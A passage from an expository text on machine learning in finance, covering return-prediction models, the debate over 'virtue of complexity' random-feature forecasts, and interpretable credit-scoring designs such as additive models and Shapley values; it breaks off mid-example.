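The networks' portfolios trade a lot. The four-layer network's monthly turnover was 127% of the portfolio's value, compared with 58% for the three-input regression. If each dollar traded cost half a cent, trading would reduce the network's 2.26% monthly return by at least 0.6 percentage points. Small companies' shares cost more to trade, and they account for some of the most impressive results. With equal weights on every share, the four-layer network's Sharpe ratio was 2.45, but it fell to 1.69 when Gu and colleagues left out the smallest companies. The risks were also considerable, with the value-weighted portfolio losing 33% in its worst month.

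Selling short added little after 2000 because the shares that the models ranked lowest had roughly flat returns. Nearly all the profit came from the shares they ranked highest.

In 2023, Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker found that deep-learning strategies earned much of their profit from shares that are difficult to trade, and at times when the whole market was difficult to trade. Leaving out very small or financially distressed companies cut the profits considerably, and reasonable trading costs cut them further. The signals were still profitable in recent years for investors who bought shares but did not sell short. *Algometrics* lists this work among the evidence for scepticism, and adds that researchers who try many models will find some that succeed by luck. It also cites work from 2025 in which more readable tree-based methods matched the gains of deep networks.

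Trading costs therefore reduce the benefit of more flexible models but do not eliminate it. They also make R² an incomplete measure of a model's value, because a slightly less accurate model could earn more after costs if it required half as much trading.

### A formula from theory against a model that learns

Economic theory offers a very different way to forecast returns. Ian Martin and Christian Wagner derived a formula in 2019 that needs no past returns at all. Options cost more when traders expect larger price movements, so their prices reveal how risky traders think a share is. The formula converts this into the return that investors should expect for bearing the risk:

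expected return above the risk-free rate ≈ M + ½(S − A)

M is the variance of the market's return implied by option prices, S is the same measure for the share in question, and A is the average of S over all shares, weighted by company value. If M is 0.04, S is 0.16 and A is 0.10 over the next year, the share's expected excess return is about 7%. The formula has no coefficients to estimate, so it cannot overfit, but it relies on approximations about how each share moves with the others.

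Joachim Grammig, Constantin Hanenberg, Christian Schlag and Jantje Sönksen compared this approach with machine learning in *Diverging Roads* (2020). At a horizon of one month, where the signal is weakest, they found it better to rely on the theory. At one year the theory still did well, and only random forests clearly beat it. They also tried a hybrid, which uses a random forest to predict the errors in the theory-based forecast, and considered it promising. As with credit scorecards that add a boosted correction, a reader can follow the hybrid's original forecast but not the correction.

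The option formula fits the triangle in "Quant 4.0" well, because it gives up versatility and gains both accuracy and explainability, at least at one month. It works only for shares with actively traded options, which rules out most of the 30,000 companies in the data of Gu and colleagues.

### The case for more parameters than observations

Kelly later made a much bolder claim with Malamud and Zhou. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models "severely understate return predictability" compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In a set of slides titled *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) sums up the advice on the number of parameters, P, as "Use the largest P you can compute". Kelly works at the investment firm AQR as well as at Yale, though according to the slides the firm may not use these methods.

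The model forecasts the US stock market's return one month ahead. It starts with 15 inputs, including dividend yields, inflation, interest rates and last month's return. The computer multiplies each input by a random number, adds up the results and takes the sine or cosine of the total. This produces one "random feature". Repeating the process with new random numbers produces more features, up to 12,000. The forecast is a weighted sum of the features, and the investor holds more of the market when the forecast is higher.

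The training data are only the previous 12 months, so there can be 1,000 features for every observation. To choose the weights, the computer uses ridge regression, which minimizes

average squared error + z × (sum of the squared weights)

The number z is a penalty on large weights. With 12 features and no penalty, only one set of weights fits the 12 months exactly, and those weights are usually huge, which makes the forecasts wild. With more than 12 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly. As z approaches zero, ridge regression picks the set with the smallest weights. Kelly calls this "ridgeless" regression.

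An example with one month of data shows why extra features can make forecasts less extreme. Suppose the market rose 1% in that month, when the only feature had the value 0.1. The feature's weight must be 10 to fit this exactly, so if its value is 1 next month, the forecast is a 10% rise. Suppose the model also had a second feature, with the value 1 in the training month. The smallest weights that fit exactly are then about 0.1 on the first feature and 0.99 on the second. If the first feature is 1 next month and the second is 0, the forecast is a rise of only about 0.1%.

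Kelly and colleagues combined this effect with the fact that more features can approximate a complicated relationship better. In their theory, forecasts are worst when there are about as many features as months of data, and improve as more features are added. The theory also predicts that the Sharpe ratio keeps rising with the number of features if the analyst sets the penalty suitably. A strategy can have a good Sharpe ratio even when its R² is negative. For example, if every forecast is ten times too large, the errors are large, but the strategy still invests the most in the months with the best returns.

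On data from 1926 to 2020, the results closely matched the theory. The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio rose to about 0.4 with the largest models, and most of this was beyond what holding the market would explain. Kelly and co-authors later reported the same pattern for bonds, commodities, currencies and foreign shares.

If these results are right, the trade-off between versatility, accuracy and explainability is very steep in finance. Each parameter an investor removed would make the model less accurate, and the losses would start long before the model was short enough to read.

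### Nagel's explanation of the 12,000 features

Other economists doubted that a model could learn from a single year of data how 15 slow-moving economic variables affect the market. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model learns almost nothing from these variables and that the profits have another source.

When there are more features than months, the ridgeless forecast is always a weighted average of the returns in the training data:

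forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is the latest monthly return and r₁₂ is the oldest. The weights depend on how similar each past month's inputs were to the current ones. Thousands of random features amount to a rule for comparing months, under which the similarity of two months is roughly e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between their 15 original inputs.

This rule would be sensible with a century of training data, because it would average the returns that followed past months with similar dividend yields and interest rates. But these change slowly, so within a single year the most similar months are nearly always the most recent ones. The model therefore gives the most weight to the latest returns and predicts that they will continue, a strategy called momentum. When the inputs are volatile, all past months look less similar to the current one, so every weight shrinks and the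 strategy takes smaller positions.

Nagel built a simple rule to imitate this. It gives the latest monthly return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and divides the total by the recent variance of the inputs. Nagel then compared it with the 12,000-feature model in three tests. In the first, both used the actual data. In the second, Nagel altered the returns so that they tended to reverse, which makes momentum lose money. In the third, Nagel flipped the direction of changes in the inputs at random, which destroyed much of their information but kept their slow movement and changing volatility. The table gives information ratios, which measure the return beyond what exposure to the market explains, divided by its risk:

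| Test | 12,000 features | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Inputs scrambled | 0.228 | 0.388 |

The simple rule beat the complex model on the actual data. Adjusting for the simple rule also cut the complex model's extra return by about two thirds, and what remained could easily be chance. In the second test, the complex model kept betting on momentum and lost money, although a model that was learning from the returns should have stopped. In the third, scrambling the inputs hardly affected the complex model. This test is less decisive than the second because the scrambled inputs still contained information about volatility, as Nagel acknowledges.

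Nearly all the gains also came before the 1970s, so even the simple rule would have been of little use to a recent investor.

Nagel found a short and fairly faithful explanation for a model with thousands of parameters, which is rare. Random features make the model look very complicated, but the position it takes is close to that of a one-line rule. The rule was also at least as accurate by the measure that matters to an investor, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and explainability for this task.

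### Other criticisms and the replies

Several criticisms concern how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. As Nagel reports, Jonathan Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random features, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts first and then calculated the Sharpe ratio, and the advantage of complexity disappeared. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models with different features produces one large model, so Buncic had not really tested simple models. They have a fair point about the number of parameters, but an investor could still ask whether a much simpler rule would perform as well.

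Buncic also criticised the model's lack of an intercept, the constant term that most regressions include. Kelly and Malamud answered that they left it out to keep the model from simply learning momentum, according to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean seminar slides. If Nagel is right, the model still amounted to a momentum strategy without the intercept.

Large penalties produce a similar result. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that, with a large penalty and a 12-month window, the forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past 12 months. The penalty leaves the economic variables with almost no influence on the forecasts.

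Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in full in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, saying that the challenges "have little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of parameters) from its effective complexity, which the penalty reduces. They also ran a placebo test, replacing the inputs with artificial ones that moved just as slowly, and the model performed worse. Nagel objects that this is no evidence that the model had been learning from the real inputs, because the artificial ones had constant volatility and the model could no longer reduce its positions in volatile times. Nagel's scrambled inputs keep the changing volatility, so they test this point better.

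Another part of their defence is that poor forecasts do not prove returns are unpredictable. Suppose ten inputs truly account for 1% of the variation in returns, and an analyst estimates their effects from 600 months of data. Errors in the ten coefficients add about 1.7% to the variance of the forecast errors, so the expected out-of-sample R² is about −0.7%, which is worse than ignoring the inputs. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), which Malamud co-wrote, uses this kind of gap between true and measured predictability to calculate a lower bound on the true amount, and applies the method to models with up to 20,000 random features. The argument is sound, but it helps economists more than investors, who cannot trade on predictability that nobody can estimate from the available data.

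Evidence from 2026 has mostly gone against the original empirical claim. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) tested training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. The model's extra return was statistically significant only with the 120-month window and a low penalty, a combination investors could not have known to choose in advance. With a window that began in 1930 and kept growing, the model had negligible ability to time the market.

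Laguerre is more favourable to random features. It derives a boundary, based on the strength of the signal and the size of the penalty, between cases where random features beat a forecast of zero and cases where they do worse. Below a certain penalty, they do worse however strong the signal is. If the relationship between inputs and returns changes over time, the signal has to be stronger for random features to beat zero, and if the signal weakens after training, extra features make the damage worse. Laguerre used these results to choose penalties for forecasting the US market, and reports substantial gains over a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. This supports using complex models with a strong enough penalty, but not the ridgeless version.

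The dispute has narrowed, because Nagel accepts that large models with suitable penalties could in principle beat artificially small ones. But the original market-timing result is weak evidence that they do, because the model's profits seem to have come from a pattern it did not learn from the data.

### Why flexible models can collapse to a flat line

Neural networks often give disappointing price forecasts, predicting almost no change. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) explains why this can be the right forecast. It covers transformers, the type of network behind large language models, when analysts train them to minimize squared error over a whole sequence of future prices.

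The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes, given what is known. If a currency is equally likely to rise or fall by one cent at each step, that average is always today's price, so the best forecast is a flat line. A flexible model with enough data should learn this forecast, and a better architecture cannot improve on it.

With less data, a flexible model may do worse than a flat line. Andreoletti proves this for the extreme case of a model that finds the most similar stretch of past prices and predicts that whatever followed it will happen again. If the unpredictable part of each price has variance σ², a flat line has an expected squared error of σ² per step. The copying model has an expected squared error of at least 2σ², because its error includes the chance movements of the past as well as those of the future.

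Andreoletti tested a transformer called PatchTST on the euro–dollar exchange rate at 30-second intervals. It trained on 811 days and forecast the next 30 steps. The comparison was a model with one parameter, which multiplies the latest price by a constant. On about 230 later days, the transformer's average squared error was 1.71 times as large, and it did worse on about 92% of the days. (The text also calls 1.71 "nearly three times" and gives 94% for the second figure, so the exact numbers are a little uncertain.)

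The theory depends on the assumption that average price changes are unpredictable, but Gu and colleagues found that returns on individual shares are slightly predictable. Andreoletti notes that the gains from machine learning come mainly from comparing shares with one another. The proof also applies to the copying model, not to transformers. In addition, 811 examples are very few for training a transformer from scratch, whereas some newer models first learn from large collections of other time series. Andreoletti suggests forecasting the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average, which makes sense because the size of price movements is much easier to predict than their direction.

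### When flexibility improves return forecasts

Flexibility is most likely to help when there are many assets to compare. Gu and colleagues had more than 6,200 shares in an average month, so a network could learn from thousands of examples of the same interaction. *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) reports only modest results for AI models that trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Some of its groups had just two to four contracts, which left little to compare. No strategy did best everywhere, and the paper suggests that some of the models mainly learned to hold a steady amount of risk in markets that were rising anyway.

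When Kelly, Malamud and co-authors applied random features to individual shares, 360 months of training data gave much better results than 12. Nagel accepts this as a sign that the model was learning real patterns. But 12 months had worked best for timing the whole market, which fits the view that the market-timing model was only following momentum.

A long history of data can include patterns that no longer hold. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysts should choose a model's complexity and the length of its training data together. A complex model needs more data, so it is more exposed to outdated data, while a simple one can learn from a short recent period. The paper's method for choosing both improved R² on portfolios of US industries by 14% compared with fixed windows and similar alternatives, with large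 gains during recessions. A simple model may therefore work best just after the economy changes, and a complex one later.

The evidence gives investors little reason to use a black box to time a single market, but it does support the usual trade-off between accuracy and explainability when choosing among thousands of shares. In the test by Gu and colleagues, a fund using the three-input regression would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61, less than half the four-layer network's 1.35. Trading costs would have narrowed that gap. A better explainable model might have narrowed it further, but it would need to include interactions between inputs, which the additive model in the test did not.

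## Models designed to be both flexible and readable

A model can include interactions and still be readable if its design limits which ones are possible. Several kinds of model do this by ruling out some relationships in advance so that people can read the rest. They should lose accuracy only where the data contain a relationship they rule out.

### One curve for each input

The oldest of these designs is the generalized additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s. For loan defaults it has the form

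z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

and converts z into a probability as logistic regression does. Logistic regression gives each input a straight line, but here each f can be a curve. The curve for debt payments could be flat up to 30% of income and steep above that.

In the classic fitting method, the computer starts with flat curves and improves them one at a time. For each input, it subtracts the effects of all the other inputs from the outcomes (rescaled if they are yes-or-no) and fits a smooth curve to what is left. It cycles through the inputs until the curves stop changing. A penalty on sharp bends makes the curves less likely to follow chance patterns.

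The reader gets one chart per input and can score an applicant by reading a value off each chart and adding up the values. This is much like using a scorecard with curves instead of bands. The model allows no interactions between inputs on the z scale.

The explainable boosting machine, which Harsha Nori and colleagues released in 2019, draws the curves with small trees. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes the procedure. Using only one input, the computer fits a small tree to the current errors, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the total, and then does the same for the next input. This can take as many as ten thousand rounds. The computer then adds up each input's trees to form a stepped curve. Steps can show a sudden jump in risk that a smooth curve would blur.

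The program can also add selected pairs of inputs, an idea from work by Yin Lou and colleagues in 2013:

z = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Once the single curves are finished, the computer roughly estimates how much error each possible pair of inputs would remove. It keeps the best few pairs and fits small trees to them. The reader sees each pair as a coloured grid. In the earlier example with four default rates, one pair term for card use and missed payments would let the model match all four rates exactly. The model still excludes joint effects of three or more inputs and every pair it did not select.

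Neural additive models, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, use the first formula with a small neural network for each f. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights of all the networks together to reduce the total error. These models produce the same kind of charts as other additive models and exclude the same interactions, so there is little reason to expect them to be much more accurate. Their main advantage is that they can use existing software and hardware for large neural networks.

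### Fixing the direction of an effect

A lender may want a guarantee that more missed payments never improve a score. This is a monotonic constraint. If f is the predicted risk, and two applicants x and x′ differ only in that x′ has more missed payments, the constraint is

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

In boosted trees, the training algorithm enforces this rule by rejecting any split that would give the group with more missed payments a lower risk. It also takes the midpoint between the two groups' values and prevents later splits from pushing the lower-risk group above it or the higher-risk group below it. If every tree follows the rule, the sum of their outputs does too.

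The constraint makes one statement about the trees true for every possible applicant, although it doesn't make the trees readable. In an additive model, the constraint removes small dips in a curve that are probably due to chance.

How much accuracy the model loses depends on whether the rule is right. Someone who never uses a credit card may be a slightly worse risk than someone who uses it a little, because the lender has seen less of how they handle debt. A rule that risk never falls as card use rises would prevent the model from capturing this difference. In the LendingClub experiment that de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso described, constraints of this kind reduced XGBoost's accuracy only slightly.

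### Short tree rules in a logistic model

Penalised logistic tree regression, which Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed in 2022, builds yes-or-no rules from small decision trees and gives each rule a weight. In the version Schwartz and colleagues use, the computer first fits a one-split tree to each input. If the best split for debt payments is at 35% of income, the rule equals 1 for borrowers above 35% and 0 for everyone else.

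Next, it fits a tree with two splits to each pair of inputs. This adds rules such as "debt payments are at most 35% of income and card use is above 80%". Twenty inputs produce 20 single-input rules and 190 pair rules, in addition to the original inputs.

The last step is a logistic regression on all of these, with a penalty on the size of the weights:

average log-loss + λ × (penalty on the weights)

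The log-loss is large when the model is confident and wrong. The usual penalty, the adaptive lasso, is heaviest on rules that looked weak in a first estimate, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. The reader gets a list of the remaining rules and their weights. The model excludes interactions among three or more inputs, and each input can enter only as a straight line and a few steps.

### Cutting 87 inputs to ten

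Schwartz and colleagues wanted credit models that were transparent and used fewer inputs. They trained XGBoost on 87 inputs from LendingClub loans and ranked the inputs by their Shapley values. They then trained the two transparent models on the top-ranked inputs. They used loans from July 2015 or earlier for training and later loans, from August 2015 to December 2018, for testing.

With all 87 inputs, the AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for the explainable boosting machine. Schwartz and colleagues found no substantial improvement from using more than ten inputs. With 20 inputs, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.672. Penalised logistic tree regression was less accurate than XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine.

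The cut is smaller than it sounds because many of the 87 inputs are yes-or-no columns that together encode a single fact, such as the borrower's state or the purpose of the loan. XGBoost's top ten inputs include whether the borrower lives in New York and whether the length of employment is missing.

It was also an easy test for a transparent model. XGBoost beat logistic regression by only 0.3 AUC points, so there was little accuracy to lose, and Schwartz and colleagues say they did not tune the original models extensively. The additive design did not reduce accuracy on these loans, but we cannot tell from these results how it would do on data like the Taiwanese card records, where XGBoost led a banded scorecard by 5.6 points.

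### How the charts can mislead

Adding nine pairs to the LendingClub model hardly improved its F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct. The score rose by at most 0.4%. Schwartz and colleagues also found the pair charts confusing. The chart for income and loan size seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, although the separate curves for the two variables showed the opposite.

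There may be no contradiction, because a pair chart normally shows only a correction to the two single curves. Suppose a high income lowers z by 0.4, a small loan lowers it by 0.3, and the correction for having both is +0.2. The chart alone makes this combination look risky, but the total effect is −0.5, so the model still rates these borrowers as safer than average. The correction only means that the two good signs overlap. If this is what happened, even people who build such models can misread a pair chart, and loan officers would probably find it harder. The people who struggled with the bike rental model earlier also had to add curves and grids in their heads.

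The number of charts also grows quickly. The 87 LendingClub inputs allow 3,741 pairs, far too many for anyone to take in.

Correlated inputs cause a different kind of error. If card limits closely follow incomes, an explainable boosting machine will tend to divide their joint effect between two curves, because it updates both curves in every round of training. Each curve then looks flatter than it would if the other input were left out. A reader could conclude that income hardly matters, when the model is using income and card limits as two measures of the same thing.

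Correlation can also make an interaction between two inputs look like a curved effect of one. If two inputs are nearly equal, their product is nearly the square of either one, so an additive model can approximate the interaction by bending the curve for one of them. Its predictions will be fine for typical borrowers, but the curve will misrepresent that input's effect, and the predictions may be poor for the few borrowers whose two inputs differ.

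One remedy is to drop overlapping inputs. Schwartz and colleagues dropped the lower-ranked input in each highly correlated pair, unless it was in the top ten, and then refilled the list to 20. The explainable boosting machine's AUC barely changed, from 0.6720 to 0.6725. Dropping an input makes the remaining input's curve steadier, but that curve then includes some of the dropped input's effect. Exempting the top ten also leaves some overlap. For example, XGBoost's top ten include one column for renters and one for people with a mortgage, and nobody in the data can be both.

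### A readable score with an unreadable correction

Some designs allow every relationship but try to keep part of the model readable. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, add a neural network to a logistic regression:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_dx_d + n(x)

Here n(x) is the network's contribution. Without a further condition, the network could take over part of the effect of income, and the coefficient on income would change while the predictions stayed the same. To prevent this, the researchers take each intermediate output in the network's second-to-last step, remove everything a linear regression on the inputs can account for, and pass on only the remainder. All straight-line effects therefore have to appear in the coefficients.

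They tested the model, called findr, on eight credit data sets. Findr can penalise differences between the scores of younger and older borrowers, but the results below don't use that penalty. The "linear share" is how much of the variation in z comes from the readable part. The last column takes the least reliable coefficient in each model and gives the share of borrowers whose predicted risk falls when that coefficient's input moves in the direction that should raise it according to the coefficient.

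| Data set | Logistic regression AUC | Neural network AUC | findr AUC | Linear share | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan cards | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% | 22% |
| South German | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 96% | 16% |
| Vehicle loans | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 81% | 20% |
| MyHome loans | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.616 | 94% | 0.4% |
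| Thomas | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 98% | 5% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% | 43% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.587 | 95% | 4% |

findr was never more than 0.7 points behind the neural network. But on the two data sets where the network helped most, the coefficients explained least. At least one coefficient in the Taiwan model is almost useless as a guide to individual borrowers, because it has the wrong direction for nearly half of them. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability has moved inside the model. The advantage of findr is that it measures the problem, so a lender can tell whether the coefficients are a fair summary.

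Medina-Olivares and colleagues also checked how often the readable part alone would classify a borrower differently from the full model. The two disagreed 8.4% of the time for Taiwan and never for UK Credit. But the researchers counted a borrower as a predicted defaulter only above a 50% risk, and only 4% of the UK borrowers defaulted, so both versions pass nearly everyone at that cut-off. A lender that refused applicants above a 5% risk could see far more disagreement.

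The network may also be capturing effects that are simple enough to plot on a chart. The researchers rescaled the numeric inputs but did not group them into bands, so n(x) had to capture any curve in the effect of age or debt. They point out that an additive model could replace the linear part. Testing that version would show how much of the 5.5-point gap in Taiwan comes from simple curves and how much from interactions, which the comparisons so far have not shown.

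### Lending to people with thin files

A thin file is a credit record with little or nothing in it. The hybrid that Kanziga and colleagues tested is intended for lenders with many such applicants, and like findr it corrects a readable model:

p = s + w × r

Here s is the scorecard's probability, r is the scorecard's error as predicted by boosted trees, and w is a weight. In the East African data, w ranged from 0.2, when s was 0 or 1, to 0.8, when s was 0.5. The designers call a prediction "fully interpretable" if the scorecard's share, s / (s + |w × r|), is at least 0.9, and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7.

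Only about 6% of predictions were fully interpretable in either Taiwan or East Africa, while 65% in Taiwan and 59% in East Africa were ML-driven. In East Africa, where the task was to predict who has a bank account, the ML-driven share was 66% for rural people and 48% for urban people. It was 68% for people with at most a primary education and 36% for everyone else. Men and women had the same share, 59%. If these were loan decisions, people with little education would be the least likely to get a clear reason.

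The figures probably exaggerate how much of the model is opaque. Only 14% of people had accounts, and Kanziga and colleagues gave them extra weight when training the scorecard so that the two groups counted equally, which inflates the scorecard's probabilities. By a rough calculation, someone with a true chance of 6.5% would get about 30% from an otherwise perfect scorecard. The trees would learn to subtract 23 percentage points, the weight w would reduce this to 16, and the scorecard's share would be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.16), or about 0.65. The prediction would count as ML-driven even though the trees had only undone the extra weighting.

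The same would happen to anyone with a true chance between about 3% and 27%. Educated and urban people are more likely to be above that range, so this could account for part of the gap between groups. A simple formula that rescales all the scorecard's probabilities would remove the distortion without any trees. In the researchers' test, one such formula cut the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.158 to 0.088, close to the hybrid's 0.085. The trees improved the ranking by only 1.5 AUC points.

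Kanziga and colleagues defined the thin-file group by low education, no mobile phone and no formal job. For this group, the hybrid's AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.782 for the scorecard and 0.856 for XGBoost. The test data included 1,559 people in the group, but only about 37 of them had a bank account, so the size of the hybrid's gain over the scorecard is very uncertain.

### Turning an equation into a sentence

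Lumadjeng and colleagues start with a model that is already transparent and ask how much of it they can remove. Their equation, which they shortened from 42 inputs to seven for loan defaults, has the form

z = a × x₁^b₁ × x₂^b₂ × … × x_d^b_d

where every x is positive. This rules out a lot. Each input can push z in only one direction, and inputs can interact only by multiplying. If a is positive, z is always above zero, so the model's raw probability can never fall below 50%. The researchers had to rescale the scores before anyone could use them as probabilities.

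To simplify the equation, they first drop the inputs with the smallest powers, since those can change the logarithm of z the least. Then they replace each remaining power with +1 or −1, which keeps only its direction. This gives a sentence such as "predict default when interest received is high and the last payment is low", although the computer still uses the exact values of the inputs. The points table and the simple count go further by recording only whether each input is above or below the median.

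The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. A model that guesses scores the value in brackets:

| Task | Full equation | Fewer inputs | Directions only | Points | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (0.10) | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Card default (0.22) | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Account fraud (0.09) | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
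| Card fraud (0.002) | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Dropping inputs barely lowered accuracy, and keeping only the direction of each input's effect lowered it only slightly on three of the four tasks. The largest loss came from turning each number into a yes or no. This was partly because the cut-offs were crude: they were set at the median, which means very little for the card fraud inputs because those were anonymous mixtures of other variables.

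The card default results also show that a simple rule can be as accurate as a model without being fully faithful to it. The directions-only rule matched the full equation's accuracy but ranked about 13% of borrower pairs in a different order.

A lender can estimate the fidelity of the directions-only rule before testing it. The first step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two scores, using only the fitted powers and the training data. If the logarithms of the inputs roughly follow bell curves, the agreement in ranking is

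τ = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

where τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For card default, the formula predicted 0.73 and the actual figure was 0.74. It was about as accurate for loan default and more accurate for card fraud, but was off by 0.24 on average for account fraud, where the main inputs were small counts and many people had tied scores.

### Forecasting returns through analysts' expectations

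Lenders can often do without interactions between variables, but the networks that forecast share returns best seem to rely on them. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025) keep the network and try to make one of its layers readable. They adapt the concept bottleneck, a design in which a network first estimates quantities people have names for and then bases its prediction only on those.

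The named quantities are nine measures of what stock analysts think of a company, such as their average forecast of its earnings per share and how much they disagree. The model works in two stages:

estimates of the nine measures = f(company data, economic data)

expected return = b₀ + b₁ × (estimate 1) + … + b₉ × (estimate 9)

The first stage, f, is a neural network with two hidden layers. The second is an ordinary weighted sum. The computer trains both at once by minimizing

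return error + λ × (sum of the nine estimation errors)

When λ is zero, the analysts' input has no effect and the model is an ordinary network. As λ rises, the nine estimates have to match the real measures more closely. A reader can see the nine estimates for a company and the weight on each, but not how the network produced the estimates.

Kim and colleagues used data on 4,683 US companies from 1994 to 2023, with 114 characteristics per company and 123 economic indicators. The out-of-sample R² for returns over the next year rose from 7.63% with λ at zero to 10.46% with λ at 0.3. A portfolio built using Gu and colleagues' method had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.44, up from 1.10. The constraint seems to have reduced overfitting by steering the network towards patterns that analysts also take seriously.

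For returns over the next month, the constraint made forecasts worse. R² was 0.72% without it, at most 0.41% with it, and slightly negative when λ was 1. This makes sense, because analysts mostly forecast earnings for the coming quarters and years. The annual result also rests on less evidence than it seems to. Forecasts made in successive months overlap for eleven of their twelve months, so the test contains only about ten separate years. Still, every value of λ tested improved the annual forecasts.

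The labels on the nine estimates are less trustworthy than the forecasts. With λ at 1, the estimates accounted for 71% of the variation in analysts' earnings forecasts, but only 5% of the variation in their latest revisions. For changes in analysts' recommendations, R² was slightly below zero, so that estimate was no better than guessing the same value every time.

Yet the forecast relied on the model's estimate of "change in recommendation". When the researchers regressed annual returns on the nine real measures, upgrades in analysts' recommendations went with higher returns. When they used the model's estimates instead, the coefficient on "change in recommendation" was strongly negative. That part of the layer must carry other information that helps to predict returns, so a fund manager would be wrong to tell clients that the model forecast a low return for a share because analysts had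 upgraded it.

The comparison also suggests that analysts' views are not the main source of the model's success. The nine real measures accounted for 0.4% of the variation in returns, and the nine estimates for 8.35%. Some of this difference arises because the estimates were trained to predict these same returns. The estimates may also be useful because they filter out analysts' biases, as Kim and colleagues argue. But the more the estimates differ from analysts' views, the less useful their names are as explanations.

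The last hidden layer has 32 units, and each of the nine estimates is a weighted sum of those units. The forecast is a weighted sum of the nine estimates, so it is also a weighted sum of the 32 units, as it would be in a network with no named layer. The architecture doesn't force the estimates to match their labels, and only the penalty λ encourages them to. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 improved the average match from 16% to 24%, but it lowered the R² for annual returns to 9.37%. An additive model is safer in this respect, because information about income can't enter the curve for missed payments unless the inputs are correlated.

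### Versatility and accuracy in these designs

Additive models and short tree rules give up little versatility within lending. A bank can use the same software for mortgages, cards and car loans, and the explainable boosting machine needs no theory of how borrowers behave. For ordinary credit records, this is evidence that a method can be versatile, accurate and explainable at once. Most of these designs are less than fifteen years old, which fits the view that the trade-off was partly a limitation of older methods.

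These models are less versatile outside tables of meaningful inputs, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel or the position of one word would mean nothing to a reader. Medina-Olivares and colleagues note that logistic regression and additive models are poorly suited to text, images and transaction histories. findr can process text through its network, but nobody can read how that part of the model uses it.

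The consensus-bottleneck model is narrower still. It needs named quantities that experts have already measured for thousands of companies, and its improvement in forecasts was clear only at horizons of six months or more.

Return forecasting is the clearest example of the accuracy that additive designs could lose. In the test by Gu and colleagues, the additive model without interactions was much less accurate than the neural networks. Last month's returns tend to reverse, to a degree that depends on company size. This pattern involves only two inputs, so an explainable boosting machine could represent it with a single pair chart. But 94 company characteristics form 4,371 possible pairs, and the signal in monthly returns is so weak that many useless pairs would look helpful by chance.

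## Explaining a black box after it has been trained

A lender or fund can also leave its model unrestricted, train it for accuracy alone, and explain it afterwards. The usual way is to feed the trained model many different inputs and study how its output changes. Such a post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. A complete and correct explanation of this kind would remove the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but in practice every method leaves something out.

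### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many credit modellers use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a model, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline. An analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. For d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

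φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs.

Suppose a black box reproduces the four default rates from the earlier example: 2% for borrowers with neither warning sign, 5% for high card use alone, 6% for a missed payment alone and 14% for both. For an applicant with both signs, and with the 2% case as the baseline, the calculation is:

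| Order | Card use adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| Missed payment first | 14 − 6 = 8 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The two values add up to 12 points, which is exactly the gap between 14% and 2%.

Now take a different model, with no interaction:

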